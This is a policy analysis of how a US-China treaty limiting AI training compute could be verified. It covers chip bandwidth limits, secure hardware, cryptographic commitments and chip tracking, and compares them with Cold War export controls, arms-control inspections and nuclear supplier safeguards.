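Inspectors might avoid looking at code altogether. The MIRI report describes limiting how fast data can travel between groups of chips as an especially promising way to do this. Connections within a group of, say, 128 chips would be fast, but connections to other groups would be very slow. A chatbot would still work, because a word of text takes up only a few bytes. Training across groups would be impractical, because the chips have to exchange updates for every parameter in the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange would involve 200 gigabytes.

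The state being checked would have to accept inspectors and monitoring equipment but could keep its software secret. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundred times less bandwidth than usual, so the limit on bandwidth between groups of chips might have to be very low. Even without any connection to other groups, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in seven and a half months. To enforce a compute limit as strict as MIRI's, the groups would have to be smaller or the inspectors would need another way to watch each group.

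The MIRI report also discusses Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEGs), which are secure processors attached to AI chips, often in an enclosure that disables the chip if somebody breaks in. A FlexHEG can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips it may exchange data with. The MIRI report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But Ansari rates the idea as still needing research and notes its designers' warning that strong physical security could take several years.

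Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose combining purpose-built hardware with a data centre that both countries control. New devices in the network of a Chinese data centre would calculate a cryptographic commitment for the data passing through it, a short string that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them. The inspectors keep the string. Later, China takes the code, weights and training data to the shared data centre, where a computer calculates the string again. If the two strings match, China has brought the true records. The inspectors' tests then run on these records and report a result, such as whether the run stayed below the limit, while the records remain hidden from the inspectors.

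The two governments would build, maintain and guard the shared data centre together. They would also inspect the hardware in every data centre covered by the treaty and keep monitoring it, because the commitments prove little if data can travel over a cable that lacks one of the devices. An alternative uses the "confidential computing" features of some existing AI chips, instead of new network hardware, to produce the commitments. This might allow a faster start, but verification would again depend on whether the chips are secure.

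To avoid understating the problem, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover. On these assumptions, they judge that rules for computation in data centres could not be verified today, but could be within a few years, or after five years of serious effort. Separate devices might take only months to design and install, but new features inside AI chips would take years.

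These estimates start from when governments decide to do the work. Harack and colleagues say their optimistic predictions require political will, and the MIRI report assumes a great deal of it. The "few years" are therefore an estimate of engineering time, and both reports leave open whether Beijing and Washington would ever agree. The MIRI report also points out that access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. If the governments signed a treaty before the new devices existed, they would have to admit more inspectors and show them more, which would make an early agreement more uncomfortable to accept.

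At this step a rival can learn little without permission. Harack and colleagues think espionage and cyber attacks can reveal important facts, but cannot provide reliable, continuing access to the details of everything another country's data centres compute. Concentrated chip supply helps some verification methods more than others. A government with influence over Nvidia and TSMC could require new security features in their chips, which is why Ansari thinks time is short. The separate devices, which Harack and colleagues consider the quicker method, depend less on the chokepoints because they do not need the most advanced factories. China and the United States could make them together on older equipment.

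### Trusting a device that a rival has handled

A monitoring device in a Chinese data centre would have to satisfy both the Chinese and American governments. China would want to be sure that the device was not copying model weights or designed to sabotage the chips on a signal. American inspectors would want to be sure that Chinese engineers, who are alone with the device most of the time, had not altered it. A treaty requires both governments to trust the same device in both countries, whereas export controls require only the American government to trust the tools, because BIS relies on its own checks and a buyer who does not trust them can refuse the chips.

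Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments use devices built to one simple, published design, watch their manufacture and take random samples apart. The devices would have no internet connection, and the host would control how much information left them. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers that repeat the declared work, while the host guarded the room. The host could block radio signals and search people on the way out. Each side would control the part it fears most, though a bribed guard or an undiscovered flaw in the machines could still defeat the arrangement.

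AI chips are much harder to check in this way than small devices. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Hardware security researchers also usually assume that someone in the supply chain, most often the designer, is honest. In a treaty between rivals, the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data centre and the user might all be working for the government under inspection. American inspectors could hardly rely on a certificate signed by a Huawei chip, and the Chinese government, which already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain hidden functions, would have little reason to accept Nvidia's assurances about training in Texas.

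Ansari proposes that treaty hardware be tamper-evident, as in the IAEA's work, rather than tamper-proof. A state may be able to defeat the device, but the attempt should leave traces that inspectors can find. He bases this on what different attackers can do. Commercial firms mostly look for weaknesses in software, well-funded groups can physically attack a few chips, and states have specialized laboratories. A state can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The more serious danger is a change at the design stage or in the factory that affects a whole production run.

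Tamper-evident seals are a more realistic engineering target than tamper-proof devices, though a strict limit on training weakens the argument from scale, since 750 altered chips would be enough for a forbidden run. Seals also depend more on access, because inspectors have to return to check them, while a tamper-proof device would keep working without further visits. China would have to promise to admit inspectors for as long as the treaty lasted, even when it had something to hide.

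Equal access rights can also expose one country more than the other. The country with the better models has more to lose from a leak, while the one with fewer chips may not want its rival to know exactly how few it has. Military work makes this worse. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can enter without seeing it. They also suggest research into data centres in containers that an army could move to a secret location after inspection, if monitoring could continue there.

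Baker and colleagues write that the host could trust a neutral inspectorate to act in good faith more easily than a rival's officials, but that the inspectorate would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could employ citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

Some proposals would also let the device restrict chips that lacked a valid licence. That would make cheating harder, but if a foreign power controlled the licences, it could shut down part of the host's economy by refusing them. Ansari considers remote disablement speculative for political reasons, regardless of what is technically possible, and notes that the IAEA has no power to switch off a member's reactors. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the host issues its own licences from known chips and the inspectors only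 observe, so China would keep control of its machines while giving up some secrecy.

### Looking for undeclared chips

Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would miss a run that used unreported chips. The 750 H100s that could reach the limit in 39 days draw only about one megawatt before cooling, which is small enough to hide among other industrial electricity users. Satellite images may reveal a new campus with its own power station, but they will not reliably reveal a few racks in an old factory, underground or spread over several cities.

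Both the MIRI report and Baker and colleagues therefore put more weight on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. If inspectors know how many chips the factories have made and where each one went, a gap in the records can reveal a hidden cluster before anyone finds the site. Concentrated supply is most useful here because a few factories are easier to watch than many. Chips that China bought or smuggled in before the treaty are harder to trace. Chips from Chinese factories can be counted only if China lets inspectors monitor production there or intelligence services find another way to estimate it.

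Outside information can provide leads. Spies may hear about a project, a supplier of cooling equipment may receive a strange order, or an employee may mention a building that is not on the list. Hiding a project also creates witnesses. For instance, a state that wants to put a data centre under the sea may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do it. Harack and colleagues regard unilateral ways of gathering information as crucial because they make it harder for a state to get away with an incomplete declaration.

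Inspectors usually have to enter a suspicious site to turn a lead into proof. This may be the hardest permission for a state to grant, because the site could be a military base or a weapons laboratory, and the government may have good reasons unrelated to AI for keeping foreigners out. Inspections limited to declared sites would be far easier to accept, but they would not cover hidden ones.

If China refused, the inspectors would still learn something. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a breach in itself and presume that it conceals a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The United States could then respond without proving that a forbidden run had taken place. This partly answers the objection from consent, because China could not withdraw its permission unnoticed. But the presumption exists only because China agreed to it when it joined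 the treaty. A refusal also does not show where the chips are or whether China has broken the limit, so the United States would have to decide how to respond without knowing either.

### Whether export tools carry over to a treaty

If export checks can later serve a treaty, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, using them now would let governments test them. The methods Avellar and Grunewald choose for checking a chip's location, user and use could be ready in about a year.

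The location methods carry over best from export licences to a treaty. An inspector who confirms that a chip is in a particular building does much the same thing under either, and the physics of signal delay does not depend on who owns the server. Using these methods would show how often chips fail to answer for innocent reasons, how much an inspection costs and whether a video tour can replace it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could stage such a tour or fake the video with AI, and a government would have more resources for that than a smuggler.

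Their checks on users and uses are less suitable for verifying a treaty. An exporter searches company filings for a buyer's hidden links to restricted firms, and compares the buyer's declared use with public information about its business. These checks may well catch a front company. But in a treaty the Chinese government is the party under inspection, so there may be no hidden owner to find. Even accurate information about a company's owner and business does not show how much compute it used or how large a model it trained.

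Mutual verification also needs stronger security than export checks. An export check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some smugglers still succeed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that well-resourced states will attempt deception, and under MIRI's limit a single undetected run is a serious breach. Export officers can also stop future sales to a suspicious buyer while they investigate. That threat does not deter a Chinese data centre that runs on Chinese chips, or an American data centre.

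Location checks built for export enforcement are hardest to reuse in a treaty where it matters who designed the tool. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS, the exporting company or a BIS-accredited auditor would carry out each check. That is sensible for enforcing American law, but if a treaty used the same arrangement, China would have to accept American software, American keys and auditors approved by its rival. The two governments could reuse the mathematics and much of the practical experience, but they would have to replace the keys, agree on who runs the servers and examine the software together. Export enforcement can therefore be a useful test of location checks, but it would not test the shared control that a treaty needs.

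For the limit of 10^24 operations, the permission needed at each step, and what is available without it, are as follows.

| Step | What the inspected state must permit | What a rival can learn without permission | Whether concentrated supply helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres and chips | Compulsory reports from owners, covering imported and home-made chips | The location and approximate power use of large sites | Partly: sales records give a second count of imported chips |
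| Confirm them on site | Repeated entry, a random choice of chips, cameras and checks of the building's design | Very little about the number of chips inside | Slightly: manufacturers' records help to identify chips once inspectors are inside |
| Confirm what declared chips computed | Monitoring devices, confidential tests of code and models, and interviews with staff | Fragments from espionage, leaks and cyber attacks | For features inside new chips, yes; separate devices do not need advanced factories |
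| Look for undeclared chips | Entry to suspicious sites, including secret ones, and monitoring of domestic chip factories | Leads from satellites, spies, suppliers and public sources | Yes for chips from foreign factories; much less for chips from Chinese ones |

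## Denial and inspection in the history of arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's weapons by satellite and later exchanged inspectors, while the United Nations inspected Iraq after it lost the Gulf War. For most of the Cold War, Western governments also withheld technology from the Soviet bloc, so the period is a reasonable test of whether the ability to withhold technology ever gave states the ability to inspect.

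### CoCom and the computers it let through

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body with no treaty and no enforcement power. Its members met in Paris, kept lists of military, nuclear and dual-use goods, and allowed exceptions only by unanimous decision. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and had fallen to 149 by 1976. CoCom closed in March 1994.

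The Soviet Union was not a member of CoCom and had no obligations to it, so the embargo on computers gave Western officials no right to enter Soviet computing centres. Western governments had to rely on intelligence. *Safeguarding Détente* (Daniels, 2022), a history of American computer exports to the Soviet Union, reports a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union built 800 computers in 1970, when American companies built 16,000. Some technology also got past the embargo. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* lists a semiconductor smuggling operation that ran from 1977 to 1980 and the diversion of a VAX computer in 1983.

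Western inspectors got into Soviet computing centres only when their governments relaxed the embargo. In 1971 Britain wanted to sell two large computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, and President Nixon agreed on condition that the British applied safeguards. In 1974 a secret memorandum made this general policy, requiring buyers of large computers to accept inspection in the sales contract. Western specialists could visit the machines, and could visit the largest ones every month. For some machines, the buyer also had to give complete records of the computations to the US embassy, where intelligence analysts could study them. The seller limited the stock of spare parts so that the computer would gradually break down if the buyer stopped cooperating. For a few machines, company engineers stayed on site for years.

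Moscow accepted all this without protest, 15 years before it admitted foreign nuclear inspectors. Daniels explains that the Soviet Union badly wanted the computers and could not build anything as good. This is the clearest Cold War case of conditional supply in computing, and it qualifies the claim that export controls never led to inspection. But the arrangement covered only machines that the West had sold, not Soviet-built computers, and no Soviet engineer inspected an American computing centre in return.

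The safeguards failed politically over how much hidden computation is too much, a question that a treaty on AI training would also raise. In 1971 an American expert panel decided that secretly diverting less than about a quarter of a computer's capacity would not be worth the Soviets' effort. In 1975 the American company Control Data applied to sell Moscow's weather centre a Cyber 76, more than 16 times as powerful as the computer the United States had approved for a Soviet truck factory. The company offered to station two employees at the centre, use unique software that only its own analyst could hold, and monitor the machine live from the United States. A group of 26 government experts still advised against the sale. They argued that military jobs lasting 100 milliseconds each could go undetected and add up to something strategically important. Control Data replied that even ten hours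 a month of such work would take 12,000 jobs a day, which its records would easily reveal. The government refused the licence in June 1977.

A much faster machine justified some extra caution, but the standard had also become far stricter as relations between the two countries worsened. The old standard would be useless for the treaty MIRI has drafted, because a quarter of the yearly compute of 100,000 H100s is enough for more than 300 training runs at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations.

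China was less accommodating than the Soviet Union. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes how Beijing refused on-site inspection of Western computers in the mid-1970s, even though it wanted them for its oil industry. When a French subsidiary of Control Data tried to sell China a Cyber 172 to process seismic data, Washington gave way and accepted a letter in place of the formal end-user statement. The seller would keep one technician on site for 18 months, with possible later visits, but the Chinese buyer did not give the technician unrestricted access to the machine. The United States approved the sale in October 1976, partly because France had been pressing for it.

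### What satellites could verify without permission

The Soviet government had objected to foreign inspectors since the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that these objections held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides agreed to rely on national technical means, such as satellites, seismographs and other ways of collecting intelligence from outside.

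The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, one on missile defences and the other, the Interim Agreement, on long-range missiles. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a US State Department account, a great deal of research had gone into verifying them without entering the other country. In Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the National Academies reproduce, each party agreed to verify compliance by its own technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's, or to deliberately conceal things in ways that would impede verification.

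SALT required some consent, because each government agreed to leave the other's satellites alone and to keep its own missile launchers visible from above. But neither had to admit inspectors, and if Moscow had broken its promise, the American satellites would still have been in orbit. The United States would not have that independence with a camera inside a Chinese data centre, because China could switch it off.

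Because the negotiators relied on satellites for verification, they limited only what satellites could count. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and the United States was then fitting its missiles with several each. A satellite could photograph a silo but could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. An AI treaty built on the same principle might limit the number of large data centres or their power supply, but it would have to leave out what the chips inside compute.

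Scher and colleagues borrow the promise of non-interference for their draft treaty and expect intelligence agencies to already know where the large AI data centres are. That would help check a list of declared sites, but it would do little to enforce a limit that 750 chips can break.

### Inspectors at each other's missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first arms control agreement between the two countries to include on-site inspection.

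Inspections began in July 1988 with a count of what each side had. In 60 days, American teams made 114 of these baseline inspections, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams made 31, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Both countries had the same rights, but American teams made more inspections because the Soviet Union had far more sites to inspect. Inspectors then watched crews destroy the missiles, mostly by blowing them up, burning them or cutting them in half, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. When a base or factory had stopped all banned activity, inspectors returned for a close-out inspection to confirm it.

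After that, each country could demand inspections at short notice, but only at designated sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quota as 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, which allowed each side up to 185 inspections over 13 years.

The treaty also allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles, and the Soviets went to a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted, and part of it looked much like the banned SS-20. The American inspectors could measure what left the factory, and X-ray it if necessary, to confirm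 it was the permitted missile. By one count, the American inspection agency carried out 452 inspections under the treaty and escorted 270 foreign teams.

In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the Pershing II and cruise missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. Moscow instead wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counted in the Western total, according to another Federation of American Scientists history. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was quite close to Reagan's original offer, so its terms alone cannot explain why Moscow changed its mind.

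By then the American missiles were also in Europe, so the treaty would remove weapons that threatened the Soviet Union, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. His government had already accepted nuclear inspectors in 1986. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but Moscow accepted American inspectors in a treaty that eliminated American missiles and sent Soviet inspectors to Utah. Access to Western technology was not part of the exchange.

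The INF Treaty became a model for later agreements, including START I on long-range nuclear weapons, under which the parties made hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The INF Treaty also shows that consent to inspection can end. Its inspection rights expired in 2001, and the treaty itself ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile.

### Inspection after defeat in Iraq

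Iraq is the best counterexample to the claim that intrusive inspection requires genuine consent. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, *Security Council resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of a ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. A Special Commission would inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others the commission chose, which is more than either superpower ever allowed the other. Economic sanctions stayed in place. The resolution passed by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and two abstentions.

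Iraq formally accepted these terms, but it had little choice because it had just lost a war and could not trade. The inspectors still depended on Iraq's daily cooperation. In 1998 the UN had to negotiate special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites, and the Security Council threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" if it broke its obligations on access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. The inspectors withdrew that December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until late 2002.

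Iraq accepted inspections under sanctions, which are a form of denial, but this does not prove that denial alone can secure inspections. Iraq had also suffered a military defeat and faced the threat of further attack, and the sanctions covered most of its trade instead of one technology. Nobody could apply the same pressure to China or the United States, since both have nuclear weapons and can veto any Security Council resolution against them.

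### Trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, combines inspection and denial. Members declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, destroy both under international supervision, and accept inspections of parts of their civilian chemical industry. According to Scher and colleagues, members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

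The convention also limits trade with countries that stay outside. It divides chemicals into three schedules, and the limits are tightest for those with the fewest peaceful uses:

- **Schedule 1** contains chemical weapons such as sarin and their closest precursors. Members may transfer them only to other members, as a WTO guide to export regulations explains, and this has applied since 1997. Each member may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection.
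- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with some commercial use, including an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks. For the first three years a member could sell them to a non-member that certified their use. Since 29 April 2000 it may not sell them to non-members at all.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics. Members may still sell them to outsiders, but the convention's Verification Annex requires them to make sure that the buyer has a permitted use. The government of the importing country has to certify this.

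By 2022 the convention had 193 members. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. The trade limits gave countries with a chemical industry an obvious reason to join, but the membership figures do not show how many joined for that reason rather than because of diplomatic pressure or a sincere wish to be rid of the weapons. The limits probably persuaded some governments that had little to hide, and that effect would be useful for an AI treaty aimed at broad membership. But the countries with the strongest security reasons for staying out have mostly done so despite the limits. Syria stayed out for 16 years and joined in 2013 as part of an agreement to destroy its chemical weapons, when the United States was threatening air strikes.

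Countries that join the convention gain access to trade by accepting the same inspections as every other member, whereas the Soviet computer buyers accepted inspections that their suppliers did not. This makes the convention easier to defend as fair, but it needs enough members that being excluded from their trade is a serious loss. A similar arrangement in a treaty between the United States and China could put pressure on third countries, but it could not bring the two to agree in the first place.

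The convention's strongest inspection right lets a member that suspects another of cheating request a "challenge inspection" of any site, but Baker and colleagues report that none has taken place. An AI treaty would need a similar right to enter suspicious sites and find undeclared chips, but such a right may exist on paper for decades without anyone learning whether a major power would honour it.

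### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

These precedents suggest that a rival can count large, visible objects without permission, and that powerful states have let foreigners into their weapons plants only when they received the same right. Observation from a distance works poorly for AI chips. Satellites can find a big data centre about as easily as a missile silo, but the photograph is much less informative because a data centre, unlike a silo, has more than one purpose. It looks the same from above whether its chips are being used to answer questions or to train a forbidden model.

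On-site inspection helps less with AI compute than it did with missiles. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and American inspectors at Votkinsk could measure a rocket stage. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation. That claim is slightly too strong while the chips are running, since power use and network traffic can give some indication of what they are computing. But an inspector who arrives a week after a training run has ended will find the same chips in the same racks, and will need records made during the run.

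*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related objection that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. The paper adds that methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous capabilities, but less so for a limit on training compute, because two governments could at least agree how to measure the amount of computation.

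AI chips are also harder to inspect than missiles because there are more of them and their use can change faster. During the INF baseline inspections, the two sides together recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items under the treaty, while a single large data centre may contain 100,000 chips. A missile force takes years to build, but an operator can switch chips to a different job in minutes. The INF Treaty allowed at most 20 short-notice visits a year. Even if all of them went to the same building, they would be 18 days apart on average, and 5,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about six days. Ansari warns that physical inspection is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines surprise visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. Its designers consider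 that level not yet feasible.

Another reason the INF Treaty was simpler is that it banned a whole class of weapon. Once the destruction was complete, a single SS-20 anywhere was a violation. AI chips would remain legal and in daily use, so finding one would not prove a violation. Chemical plants are a closer comparison, because they also do legitimate work and have commercial secrets to protect. In the 1990s, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. That convention still has no formal verification, and Baker and colleagues call its record of violations notorious. American AI developers have at least as much to lose from a leak, so Washington could well be the government that refuses to admit inspectors.

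The American inspectors stationed permanently at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk may be the most useful precedent. They could check what left the factory, so they did not have to search the rest of the country for missiles. AI chips also come from a small number of plants, and inspectors at the gates could count them before they reached data centres. At a Chinese plant, though, inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission, just as the Americans needed Soviet permission at Votkinsk.

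## How nuclear suppliers made inspection a condition of sale

When Western governments sold computers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, they could inspect those computers but not the ones that Soviet factories made. Nuclear suppliers also began by requiring inspection only of what they supplied. In 1992 they agreed that a country without nuclear weapons would have to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to international inspectors before it could buy a reactor or reactor fuel. This is probably the strongest precedent for using control of supply to obtain consent to inspection.

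### Inspecting the purchase or the whole programme

Safeguards are the measures by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. They include visits, seals, cameras and detectors, as Bowen (2021) explains in *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs*. Safeguards can cover just the item a supplier sold, or they can be full-scope and cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities.

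India shows how much it matters whether a sale requires inspection. After its first nuclear test in 1974, India had 15 major nuclear facilities running or under construction, 12 of them outside IAEA safeguards, according to *U.S.-India safeguards dispute*. The United States had supplied only one, the Tarapur power station. Inspectors there could count the fuel that arrived, watch the used fuel, and track the plutonium that formed in the uranium fuel as the reactor ran. They could not enter the CIRUS research reactor, which Canada had agreed to supply before the IAEA existed and which made the plutonium for the 1974 test.

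Full-scope safeguards would have required India to declare the uranium and plutonium at all its civilian sites, whoever had built them. Inspectors could then have compared the amounts across the whole country to look for missing material. Safeguards on the purchase alone do not allow this comparison, so a buyer can run its power stations on inspected foreign fuel and save its own uranium for weapons.

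The same thing could happen with AI chips if American inspectors could check only the Nvidia chips in China. Chinese developers could do their ordinary work on those and use Huawei chips for a forbidden training run. A limit on training therefore needs the equivalent of full-scope safeguards.

### From the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the London meetings

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and accepts full-scope safeguards. Under Article III.2, a member may not supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless the material involved is under safeguards. A supplier selling to a country outside the treaty therefore had to require safeguards only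 on what it sold.

The treaty did not list the equipment, so between 1971 and 1974, 15 supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what Article III.2 covered. The Zangger Committee's list became known as the Trigger List, because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer also had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, and to pass them on only under the same conditions. According to the committee's own history in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the members wanted to meet their treaty obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition". They kept the arrangement informal, but agreed to tell each other every year, in confidence, what they had exported to countries outside the treaty.

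India's test in May 1974 showed that a country could make a nuclear explosive with the help of technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. The Zangger Committee was poorly placed to respond, because France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and would not work through a body tied to it. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff therefore decided to bring the main suppliers together outside the committee. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975, and eight more countries joined them over the next two years. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

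*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British government files, describes how the suppliers quickly agreed on a common list and most of the conditions of sale. Buyers had to guard nuclear material against theft, and could not use an imported enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's permission. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology, but did not define it. The IAEA published these guidelines in February 1978. The guidelines still required safeguards only on what the supplier sold.

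### Why the suppliers stopped there

A supplier that asks for more inspection than its competitors may lose the sale and get no inspection at all. In 1979, for example, Argentina chose a West German reactor over a cheaper Canadian one, partly because Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards. Some American officials likewise justified reactor sales by arguing that another country would otherwise supply the reactors, perhaps with weaker safeguards (Sarkar 2018). The argument is reasonable for each supplier, but if all of them follow it, the buyer can choose the weakest conditions on offer.

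Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, blames commercial interest for the group's failure to go further. He took part in the London meetings and chaired the group's 1992 meeting as a Polish ambassador. Stewart puts more weight on French politics. In 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven original suppliers supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would follow if France did. But France regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom.

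The two explanations are hard to separate. French officials said they wanted common rules to stop suppliers from competing by offering weaker conditions, so they understood the commercial problem but still refused the strictest solution. Whatever France's motives, the other suppliers could not impose the condition effectively while one large exporter stayed out.

In August 1975, British officials looking for a way around the French refusal considered a "contamination" rule, under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. Inspection would have spread through a buyer's nuclear industry as the imported material moved. The Americans doubted that France would like this much better. They hoped France might accept full-scope safeguards only for buyers of sensitive equipment, but it did not agree to that either.

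Jimmy Carter, who became US president in 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. His administration started an international study of the fuel cycle and let the suppliers' meetings lapse. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had in effect postponed the full-scope question indefinitely. The group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991.

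### The American law and the 1992 condition

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Congress passed in March 1978, bars American companies from exporting reactors, nuclear fuel or sensitive nuclear technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards cover all that state's peaceful nuclear activities. The U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* gave exporters 18 months to file applications under the old rules. After that, the president could waive the safeguards requirement if refusing an export would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or security, but Congress had 60 days to block the first such export to each country.

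The law also affected existing customers, who had bought reactors on easier terms and now needed fuel. Washington had more leverage over them than over new buyers, because a reactor's owner cannot easily switch to a different design. Imposing stricter terms on existing customers also made the United States look like an unreliable supplier.

Canada adopted the condition in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. Japan did not adopt it until 1989 and Germany until 1990, so a determined buyer could still find major suppliers with easier terms more than a decade after the American law. By October 1991, Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted it too, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of a British diplomatic document. Germany, with Australian support, then proposed adding the condition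 to the common guidelines.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme did much to change the suppliers' minds. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors found that the programme had used equipment and materials from many of them. The end of the Cold War also gave France less reason to stay outside the NPT, and it joined the treaty in August 1992. Stewart argues that with France joining, the suppliers could demand full-scope safeguards without disrupting trade among themselves. Commercial interest had once worked against the condition but now partly favoured it. Most suppliers had already adopted it nationally, so a common rule changed little for them and protected them from being undercut.

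The 27 countries that followed the guidelines adopted the condition in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), they should not authorize exports of Trigger List items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it has an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material "in its current and future peaceful nuclear activities". The words "current and future" extend the condition to facilities that the buyer has not yet built. Suppliers may make an exception when an export is essential for the safe operation of an existing facility, if safeguards apply there. The condition does not apply to agreements and contracts that already existed.

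In Warsaw the suppliers also agreed on controls for about 65 dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. If one member refuses to sell such an item, it notifies the others, and they should not approve the sale without first consulting it. This rule is meant to stop competitors from taking a sale that another member has refused. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government still decides on its own licences.

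By then most countries had already accepted full-scope safeguards by joining the NPT, so the condition's success depended mainly on whether it got the few holdouts with serious nuclear programmes to accept them too.

### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Argentina and Brazil had both refused to join the NPT and built facilities that no inspector could visit. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. That December they signed an agreement with the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under safeguards. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and in 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed that it had built and later dismantled six nuclear weapons.

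All three decisions came before the Warsaw meeting, so the common condition did not cause them, though the governments may have expected it. Conditions set by individual suppliers are a more plausible influence. Germany, which had sold power reactors to both Argentina and Brazil, began requiring full-scope safeguards in 1990, a year before the two countries accepted them.

However, the American law had been in force since 1978 without producing this result. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had learned to enrich uranium, and South Africa had produced enough enriched uranium for its weapons. Both countries had shown that they could continue their nuclear programs without some foreign supplies, though at considerable cost.

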